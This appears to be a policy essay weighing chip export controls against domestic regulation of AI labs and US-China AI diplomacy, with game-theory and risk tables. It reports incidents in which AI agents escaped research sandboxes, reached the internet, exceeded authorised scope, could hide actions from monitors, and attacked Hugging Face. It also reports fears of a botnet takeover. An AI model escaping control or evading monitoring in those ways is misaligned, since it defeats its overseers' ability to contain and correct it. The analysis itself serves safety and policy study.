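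OpenAI's September pause followed another escape. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the holes. It reported finding no easy way out that the agents could have hidden from its monitors.

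So 11 days was long enough to do useful work but, at about 5% of an eight-month gap, too short to endanger anyone's lead. Outsiders can't yet confirm how good the repairs were. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they reported in October.

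The withheld release is a different kind of restraint. In late September, Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI found the problem through its own tests rather than learning of it from a victim, and gave up sales as a result. Self-policing is supposed to work this way, but the report came about a week after the internet escape, when another incident would have been especially damaging to OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra was still on sale.

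A lab that withholds a model may still keep developing it. Elon Musk of xAI doubted that research would slow but thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a new model would limit its misuse but not the risk of losing control of it inside the lab.

Anthropic's November decisions fit the defence of current policy best. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January, and its CEO, Amodei, promised to wait longer if he was not satisfied by then. It also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei wrote that the delay was not prompted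 by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems, but did not say how many were serious.

Anthropic was at or near the top when it accepted a six-week delay, which is nearly as long as the median stay there. So a leading lab can choose to slow down without an accident forcing it to. It is harder to say why Anthropic did, because several other pressures could each have mattered as much as its lead. Amodei had been telling the whole industry to slow down since September and would have looked foolish if his own company hadn't. METR had just published findings that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also describes mounting calls in Washington for new restrictions.

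Amodei's waiting period shows how competition can shorten a slowdown. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

If Anthropic finished such a model every 90 days (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research 16% of the time, and a 60-day wait 67%. The previous model would go on helping, so the actual slowdown would be smaller. Amodei says the period may grow and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. He thinks two or three months would be right, but his company waits two weeks. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, attributes the difference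 to investors and the race with other labs. China would be part of that race, but a rival seven weeks behind is a stronger reason not to wait two or three months than one eight months behind.

Only one entry in the table clearly followed from being ahead. Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to selected partners in April because no competitor was selling an equivalent. By June the company was selling Fable 5 to the public.

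A lead over China may still have been necessary for the other pauses, even though it didn't cause them. A lab that feared a Chinese rival would pass it within days might not have stopped after an incident, and Washington might have pressed it to continue. Alberto similarly thinks the slowdown Amodei calls for is feasible because China is so far behind. Nobody can check whether the lead was necessary without a year in which the gap was zero for comparison.

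### Slower, if the others are slower too

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's internal rules for dangerous models. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

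There is a fair argument for the change. If only the careful lab stops, the careless ones reach the dangerous systems first. A defender of chip controls could even welcome the change, since Anthropic now treats a lead as a condition for stopping. But the competitor it needs to lead can be American, and when first place changes hands every seven weeks, Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead over OpenAI, however far behind DeepSeek is.

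In June Anthropic set an even harder condition for a full pause, saying it would support one only if well-funded labs at or near the frontier "in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). A lead over China can't meet that condition, because China would have to join. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The November delay is evidence against that last claim, but weak evidence, because it was only six weeks long.

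In his September essay, Amodei explains why he changed his mind about speed. He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He wrote that studying them for that purpose would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Models are now good enough to learn from. Because a month of delay is worth more once researchers have something dangerous to study, this is a strong argument both for having regulated lightly in the early years and for stopping now.

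Two developments persuaded him. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets it out, the remedy has three steps:

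1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get the same kind of access as employees and check that a lab does what it promises. Anthropic committed to this alone, and OpenAI followed.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

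Only the first step can be taken by one company alone, and it only makes a slowdown possible to verify. Even on this step, thezvi finds that evaluators have not received the full access the labs promised, because the labs have trade secrets to protect. Amodei warns that some useful forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support. He presumably means antitrust law, which makes it risky for competitors to agree to produce less. So under light regulation, the labs may be unable to slow down together even if they all want to.

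Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable, which is longer than any gap CAISI measured in 2026. If the American industry took an extra year while China lost no time, an eight-month lead would become a four-month deficit. In practice Chinese labs would slow somewhat as well, because they learn from American models. He would narrow the difference further with tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His plan needs common limits on the labs as much as it needs chip denial.

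The essay links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that uses the same slogan. Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. A company also gives up very little by signing a letter or writing a post.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls for a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. A leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to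 believe that AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find that out, or why it would then keep the promise.

OpenAI published its own essay on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. OpenAI proposes that developers prove their safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes it as saying that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI also decided to publish a technical measure of its models' progress, which it considers commercially sensitive. This slightly reduces labs' uncertainty about what the others have.

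Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, disagrees with both companies. In September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If each lab delays when its own model needs it, nobody has to slow the rest. Meta is a weak example, though, because it wasn't in the lead and had less to lose by waiting.

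The labs with the most to lose have slowed down on their own for days or weeks at a time, while their chief executives ask for a common rule that would slow all labs for months or years. They have an interest in asking, since the rule would also hold back their competitors, but the request is consistent with how briefly they have slowed down alone. Light regulation provides no such rule, so it leaves only the short voluntary slowdowns.

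### The American atomic bomb

The United States has held a decisive technological lead over dangerous rivals before. It built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Work at Los Alamos continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb that July and used two against Japan in August.

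The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, once he knew that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist who left for that reason. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) he recalled why his colleagues stayed after the original reason for hurrying was gone. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan sooner.

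That could happen again with AI. Rendall and colleagues suspect that China is not racing to superintelligence. Even if Washington learned this for certain, American labs would still face pressure from investors and competition from each other.

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it tried to use that position to make the world safer. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere and inspect for violations, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

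The United States kept testing and building atomic bombs while it negotiated. It exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech. Declassified figures show its stockpile growing from 9 weapons in 1946 to 170 in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

American restraint might not have changed much, because Stalin had begun a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945 and would probably have continued it despite almost any American offer. The US did slow down somewhat in the first two years of its nuclear monopoly, when scientists went home and weapons production faltered, but nobody intended this as a safety measure.

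One government ran the atomic bomb programme and could have ordered it to stop, whereas several companies are competing to develop AI and no official has that power over them. If a single leader with that control didn't slow down, several competing ones seem less likely to. But in 1945 the war with Japan gave the Americans an urgent reason to continue that AI labs lack.

The more important difference is that a bomb mostly threatens the people it is dropped on, while an AI system that escapes control also threatens its builders. When the Los Alamos physicists faced a possible danger to themselves, that a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, they did the calculations and went ahead only when they were satisfied that it could not. An AI lab that believed its next model might kill its own staff would probably check too, but no lab has a comparable calculation that would settle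 the question.

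## Does chip denial help or hinder an agreement with China?

Chip controls raise the problem of who has to move first, as the Baruch Plan did in 1946. Washington could relax them to bring China into serious talks about AI, or keep them until China agrees to something.

One country's caution may do little good if the other carries on, as in Gan's two-country model. An agreement that slowed both countries would do more. If chip denial ruined the chance of an agreement, that would be a large loss to weigh against a few months of lead, and the fifth premise behind current policy would be doubtful.

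### Bargaining from ahead

Supporters of denial think China will accept limits only if it is losing the race, because a government that expects to win has little reason to stop. They compare the controls to weapons, which countries give up as part of a treaty and not beforehand. Anthropic's *2028* paper similarly argues that engagement with China works best when the United States has a large advantage.

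Washington could also offer to ease the controls as part of a deal. For example, it could allow China a yearly quota of good chips for as long as China let inspectors into its largest data centres.

The US can trade chips for concessions only if Beijing wants the chips. Beijing discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200, and on 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China would presumably give up more for Nvidia's best chips or for chipmaking machines, but Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy.

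Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives other reasons to expect China to concede little in exchange for looser controls. Smuggling and more efficient methods already weaken the controls, and Washington keeps changing its mind about them. Chatham House worries about the allies who have to plan around these changes, but they also matter to Chinese negotiators, because China might make a concession this year and see the controls tightened again next year.

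Congress could make the controls more stable by writing them into law, as the newest draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act would do for the best chips. But they would then be less useful in bargaining with China, because a president couldn't lift them without Congress.

Supporters also hope that tracking chips will make an agreement easier to verify. Checking a limit on training runs requires knowing where the large clusters of chips are, and the tracking in the Chip Security Act would help with that. But the act covers only American chips. When denial leads Chinese buyers to order from Huawei instead of Nvidia, more of China's computing power runs on chips whose location isn't reported to anyone outside China. Inspectors might get a better count if Washington let China buy a known number of chips that report their location, though China would then have more compute. The need for verification therefore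 supports tracked sales at least as much as it supports denial.

### How the controls look from Beijing

Paul Triolo, who analyses technology competition between the US and China, argues against the chip controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). He says US policy has blocked an international safety regime and will continue to, because no guardrails can work globally without China's government and companies.

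Triolo is also worried about war. Many people in Washington believe that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lasting ability to get its way against any rival. If both governments believe this, neither will readily let the other build it first. Nobody can tell exactly how close a lab is, so a government might attack data centres on a guess. Taiwan is the obvious place for a conflict, because TSMC makes the chips that American labs depend on. Triolo thinks that if Beijing believed those labs were nearing AGI, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not.

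Denial could make a war over Taiwan more likely. As long as Chinese AI companies can buy TSMC's best chips, a war that stopped its factories would hurt them too, and denial weakens that reason to avoid war. The effect on Beijing's decision is probably small, since China also gets many ordinary chips from Taiwan and would lose far more than chips in a war.

But much of Triolo's argument is about racing, and a country can deny its rival chips without racing. Beijing would fear an American lab on the verge of AGI even if Nvidia sold freely in China. Much of *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is also about racing. Rendall and colleagues, including both of them, cite its warning that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. They add that a nuclear power that was falling behind might hand launch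 decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments also can't count AI the way they count missiles, so both sides could go into a war expecting to win.

These are reasons for the United States not to hurry. It could keep every chip control and also slow its own labs, which would give Beijing some evidence that the controls were about safety. Under current policy, Beijing sees Washington hold back Chinese labs while letting American ones go as fast as they like, which is what a bid for dominance would look like. So the hostility argument counts most heavily against combining chip denial with light regulation at home, and stricter domestic rules would weaken it.

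### When would both countries pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that four quantities determine whether each country would gain by cheating on a joint pause, whatever the other did. Critics of a pause usually say that each would.

In their model, two states each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing at W = 1 and as much as the winner at W = 0. Losing control of the AI harms both states by C, which can be greater than 1. The model also includes the gap in capability and the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build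 superintelligence.

A stripped-down version shows how these fit together. A pause slows a state without ending its effort, so a state that pauses can still win. Let p be its chance of winning if both states pause, and q its chance if it alone races. Breaking the pause pays when

q(0.85 − 0.15C) + (1 − q)(1 − W) > p + (1 − p)(1 − W)

which simplifies to

C < W(1 − p/q)/0.15 − 1

The table applies this to some invented cases.

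| Situation | W | p | q | The state breaks a joint pause if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even race, loser gets nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Even race, loser keeps something | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Even race, cheating might not work | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Leader that wins either way | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| Laggard that can win only by racing, loser gets nothing | 1 | 0 | any | 5.7 |
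| Laggard that can win only by racing, loser keeps something | 0.7 | 0 | any | 3.7 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to keep, because cheating gains less. Uncertainty also helps, because a cheat can't be sure of winning. Roussel and colleagues find the same in the full model. When the states are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe enough, both race. If both fear it enough, both pause. Between these cases are a region of trust, where each would pause if confident that the other would, and a region where the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

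Chip denial moves the United States towards the leader's position and China towards the laggard's, which makes the United States more willing to pause and China less willing. In the simplified version, the size of the laggard's chance doesn't matter, because a country that is certain to lose under a joint pause prefers even a 5% chance of winning to none, unless it is very afraid of what it might build.

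That counts against the leverage argument, which holds that a rival becomes more willing to stop as it falls further behind. But the model does not include trades. If Washington offered chips, or a share of the benefits of American AI, in return for a pause, losing would be less bad for China and W would fall. Gan's calculations also gave mixed results. Denial made a pause easier to police, but an expected advantage for the leader made the pause shorter.

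W also covers hostility between the two states, so the controls can affect it directly. If the controls led Beijing to believe that the winner would dominate the loser completely, raising W from 0.7 to 1, China would break the pause whenever C was below 5.7, rather than 3.7. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that winning would bring a decisive advantage, and if leaders came to agree with them, W would fall.

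How much leaders fear losing control probably matters more than any of this. A government would put C well above 5.7 if it thought superintelligence could kill everyone, but not if it expected a bad industrial accident. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, and cite polls in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Those polls don't measure the views of Chinese leaders, which matter just as much.

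The paper has not been peer reviewed. It treats each country as a single player, which leaves out the race between American labs. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. None of this affects the algebra, but it is a reason to examine the 15% figure closely.

### Promising not to use a lead

The country leading in AI could also try to make its lead less frightening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival as states, even if it could. They call this use of AI "trampling", and fear of it could tempt a rival to start a preventive war.

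Promises of this kind are hard to believe. An aggressive government could make one and break it once it had the advantage, and the gains might be too large for any ordinary penalty to deter it. Even a sincere president will leave office, and people who don't want to dominate anyone may feel differently once they can. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking his word to an adversary if the country seemed to gain by it. They use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible. These avoid the problem of trust, but some of the mechanisms they consider rely on technology that doesn't exist yet.

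Beijing is easier to reassure if it isn't certain of the danger. To use invented figures, suppose it would consider a strike only if it put the risk of America using a decisive advantage against it above 10%. If Beijing is sure that such an advantage is possible and that America will get it, it can accept at most a 10% chance that America would use it. If it thinks each of those first two things is only 50% likely, it can accept a 40% chance, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Chip denial could therefore make reassurance harder. If the controls persuaded Beijing that America was bound to win any race for such an advantage, the chance it could accept would fall from 40% to 20%.

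Diplomats and scholars call an action a costly signal when the sacrifice it involves makes it believable, as when a country mobilises troops in a crisis. Chip denial is a costly signal because American companies lose sales in China. Beijing can infer from it that Washington is serious about staying ahead, but not what Washington would do with the lead.

According to a study that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. If they see today's labs the same way, a private company's rush to develop AI will look to them like national policy, even if the US government leaves the labs alone.

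### From Washington to Shenzhen

Both arguments had a loose test in the autumn of 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Nobody had said which incidents would count, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

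Six days later the Commerce Department announced its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (The Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026), the same day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

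Chip denial did not wreck the Shenzhen talks. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. China's official summary called for more coordination on AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control. It didn't mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By the American account, which Bessent gave afterwards, the leaders agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

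So Triolo's prediction that the controls would keep blocking progress looks too strong, although a dialogue is a long way from the safety regime he had in mind. Beijing does sometimes break off security talks over other disputes, as it did in July 2024, when it suspended arms-control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. But it didn't do so over chips in 2026. And in November 2024, when the chip controls were already two years old, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

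The outcome also gives little support to the leverage argument. China agreed to measures that required little of it, but to no inspections or limits on training. Washington didn't offer to trade the chip controls for such limits. Bessent treated the military understanding as separate from competition, and said American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The timing also fits the argument poorly, because the two countries agreed on the dialogue in September, after Washington had loosened the rule on the H200 and before it tightened the one on rented chips.

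The new rule may have given Beijing a reason to be friendly. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop the spiral of new controls and should "negotiate night and day" with the officials friendliest to it. That gives Washington some leverage, but China has leverage too, because it can restrict exports of rare earths and of minerals such as gallium and germanium, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January. If Washington uses its chip controls to secure minerals and farm sales, it will have less to offer China in exchange for limits on AI.

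Shenzhen is also an imperfect test of hostility, because Beijing may not expect the rule to be enforced. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calls the rule a landmark but considers its enforcement uncertain, after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. An unenforced rule gives China little reason either to bargain or to walk out.

Trump's position changed most. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. A run of technology outages at home then led him to replace the White House cyber director, and by November he was saying the technology "may be too super". Pressure on China can't explain his change of mind. It looks more like the moratorium model, in which a state becomes more willing to hold back as its fear of the technology grows.

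A real agreement would also have to bind American labs, and light regulation makes that harder. If the president signed a joint pause in Miami, where he and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, he would have to ask Congress for a law, stretch the export rules, or hope that the companies complied voluntarily. Beijing would have good reason to doubt that he could keep his commitment. Even the FRONTIER Act would not let a president carry out a pause agreed with China, because each suspension under it requires a finding of danger at a particular developer.

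## What evidence could tell the two readings apart?

Beijing and the Americans who argue about the policy both have to guess what Washington wants its lead for. Defenders see the policy as a way to gain time for safety, while critics see it as a plan to win a race with nobody overseeing the fastest labs. Often one side is asking whether policymakers intend to reduce catastrophic risk, and the other is asking whether the policy reduces it, whatever they intend.

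Evidence about a policy's intent doesn't show whether the policy reduces catastrophic risk. A government that cared only about military power could still make the world safer by keeping chips from a lab that publishes the weights of its strongest models. A rule meant to improve safety can also backfire, as in Gan's two-country model, where a monthly cap on risk raised the chance of catastrophe.

Intent matters more for forecasting, because a buffer helps only if someone later uses it, and a government that wants safety is more likely to pass a law requiring the labs to use it.

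### What officials gave as the reason

In its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the first chip controls were meant to keep advanced computing from China's "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and from its intelligence and surveillance work. These dangers all come from a state using AI as it intends, rather than from a system that its own developers can't control.

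Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had rejected the old aim of staying "only a couple of generations ahead" of rivals. In technologies such as advanced chips, he said, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The rule largely carried out that part of the speech, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022).

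An official who wants the largest possible lead has no months to spare for caution, whereas Amodei's buffer is a lead with a quarter set aside for it. Still, Sullivan spoke ten weeks before ChatGPT came out, and he was discussing technology in general, including biotech and clean energy, so his not mentioning runaway AI is only weak evidence that he would have dismissed it.

By January 2025 Biden's officials had moved closer to the safety argument. The press release for the AI diffusion rule listed chemical and biological weapons and offensive cyber operations among the dangers, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

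The Trump administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial archived copy, the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Defense One (2025) quotes the plan as calling the denial of compute to adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". The White House acknowledged in the plan that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, and it recommended research on controlling them. But even its reason for studying the risks of American models concerned foreign adversaries. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the plan calls those risks "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

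The November 2026 rule has a narrower purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it in *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* as making sure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements".

All of this is weak evidence, partly because BIS has to justify its rules on the national security and foreign policy grounds set out in the 2018 export control law. An official who worried mainly about loss of control would therefore still present a chip rule as a national security measure.

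Statements are also easy to make and abandon. In the Action Plan, the White House said that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent" AI laws. Five months later, Trump ordered his task force to act against state AI laws, and in February 2026 his staff opposed Utah's transparency bill.

### Tests that cost something

A choice is better evidence of a motive when it requires a sacrifice that only that motive would justify. Refusing chip licences loses Nvidia sales, so it is evidence against a purely commercial motive, which would put the income of American firms and the Treasury first. But it can't separate a safety motive from a military one, because officials with either would accept that loss. Slowing American labs would distinguish the two motives, because it gives up some of the lead over China. A government that wants military advantage has little reason to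 do that, while one that wants the lead as a safety buffer must do it at some point.

| Test | Safety motive predicts | Military-advantage motive predicts | Commercial motive predicts | Observed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published trigger for slowing US labs | Yes, a size of lead or a level of danger | No | No | None |
| Domestic rules as the lead grows or after incidents | Binding duties follow | The government gets early access to models | Voluntary promises at most | Two voluntary schemes, no binding duty |
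| Chips sold for a fee or traded in talks | Only in return for safety limits | No | Yes | H200 sales cleared for a quarter of the revenue |
| Security duties on US labs | Yes | Yes | No | No binding federal standard |
| Response to an offer of mutual limits | Accepts if inspectors can check them | Accepts only if they preserve the lead | Accepts if trade improves | Untested |

Federal policy sets a threshold for American models, but a lab whose model crosses it doesn't have to slow down. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered" (National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026).

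Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft gave the government 90 days to review a new model, not 30, and that an early version would have made the review mandatory. Officials had that option weeks after Mythos Preview had shown what the new models could do, but the president signed a weaker order. Three days later he signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoking some of Biden's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Together, the order and the memorandum fit a military motive much better than a safety one.

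Defenders can fairly say that part of the second test has not been run yet. They never promised strict rules at a lead of four to eight months, and nobody has seen what Washington would do with a lead of two years. There is already evidence on the other part, what happens after incidents. By December, the federal response to the summer's break-ins was a voluntary accord and some bills that had not passed.

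The Biden administration did better on this test. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the chip controls, and Biden signed an order that imposed a reporting duty on American developers. The duty was mild, but a government interested only in beating China would have had little reason to impose it.

The sale of H200s is evidence against both a safety motive and a military one. Lau and colleagues write that it followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, and that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. That influence is unproven, but the fee is already established.

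Washington has bargained with other export controls too. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. The government suspended the change for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register 2025), as part of a trade truce in which China also put off new limits on rare earths. A military planner might have accepted the bargain because rare earths go into missiles and jets, but it offered nothing to someone worried about AI catastrophe.

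The November 2026 rule supports the other reading, because American chips in Malaysia are worth less if their owner can't rent them to Chinese companies. But its timing makes it weaker evidence that BIS acted on principle. The National Law Review recounts that BIS went about eighteen months without replacing the diffusion rule. It then acted 18 days after The New York Times reported on Alice Huang, and 13 days after the midterms.

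A government that feared either catastrophe or the Chinese military would want American labs to guard their model weights, so the lack of a mandatory security standard is hard to explain on either reading. A commercial motive would explain it, and so would a sincere belief that federal rules do more harm than good, which is the simplest reading of the "red tape" passage. Officials who believe that might care a great deal about catastrophe and still fail most of the tests in the table. They could, with very little effort, publish the conditions under which they would change their minds.

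### How much delay can strict rules be worth?

To show whether the policy reduces risk, researchers have to compare light and strict rules for American labs, with China denied chips in both cases. None of the evidence above does this.

Let p be the chance that American labs cause a catastrophe under light rules, and a the share of that chance that strict rules would remove. Strict rules also slow the labs, which raises the chance that a rival takes the lead by Δq. If a rival does lead, the risk of catastrophe is higher by r. Strict rules then save a × p and cost Δq × r, so light rules are better only if

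Δq × r > a × p

Suppose p is 4%, a is 25% and r is 20%. Strict rules then remove one percentage point of risk, and light rules carry less risk only if strict ones would raise the chance of a rival leading by more than 0.01/0.20, or five percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the next table, which changes one of them at a time.

| What changes | p | a | r | Δq must exceed |
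|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| The rules only require disclosure | 4% | 5% | 20% | 1 point |
| American labs are nearly safe | 1% | 25% | 20% | 1.3 points |
| American labs are as dangerous as a racing state in Roussel and colleagues' model | 15% | 25% | 20% | 19 points |
| A rival's lead adds little danger | 4% | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| A rival's lead adds a great deal | 4% | 25% | 50% | 2 points |

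The threshold means little until someone estimates how far a given delay raises Δq. One way is to treat the American lead at the critical moment as uncertain, spread in a bell curve around an average of L months. If the standard deviation is six months (an invented figure) and strict rules cost American labs d months, then

chance that a rival leads = Φ(−(L − d)/6)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With an eight-month lead and no delay, the chance is 9%. A three-month delay makes it 20%, so Δq is 11 points. The next table does the same for the delays worked out earlier, using CAISI's two gaps and a two-year lead.

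| Delay to American labs | Δq with a 4-month lead | Δq with an 8-month lead | Δq with a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days (rules that take 2% of compute) | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | about 0 |
| 30 days | 5.5 points | 3 points | about 0 |
| 3 months | 18 points | 11 points | under 0.1 points |
| 6 months | 38 points | 28 points | 0.1 points |

With a threshold of five points, strict rules are worth having if they shorten a four-month lead by less than about 27 days, or an eight-month lead by less than about 47 days. Disclosure rules remove less risk, so their threshold is one point, which they just clear with either lead. A six-month hold fails badly with both leads but passes easily with a two-year lead.

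### Which evidence bears on which number

The argument over p, the risk from American labs, draws mostly on the break-ins of 2026. They show that barriers fail and that labs can be slow to notice, but not how often such failures become catastrophes. The experts behind the 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model don't know that rate either. Embedded evaluators could collect better evidence by recording, for each new generation of models, how often agents exceed their authorised scope and how far they get before someone stops them. Under light rules, though, outsiders learn mostly what the labs choose to disclose, so they lack much of the evidence needed to test the policy.

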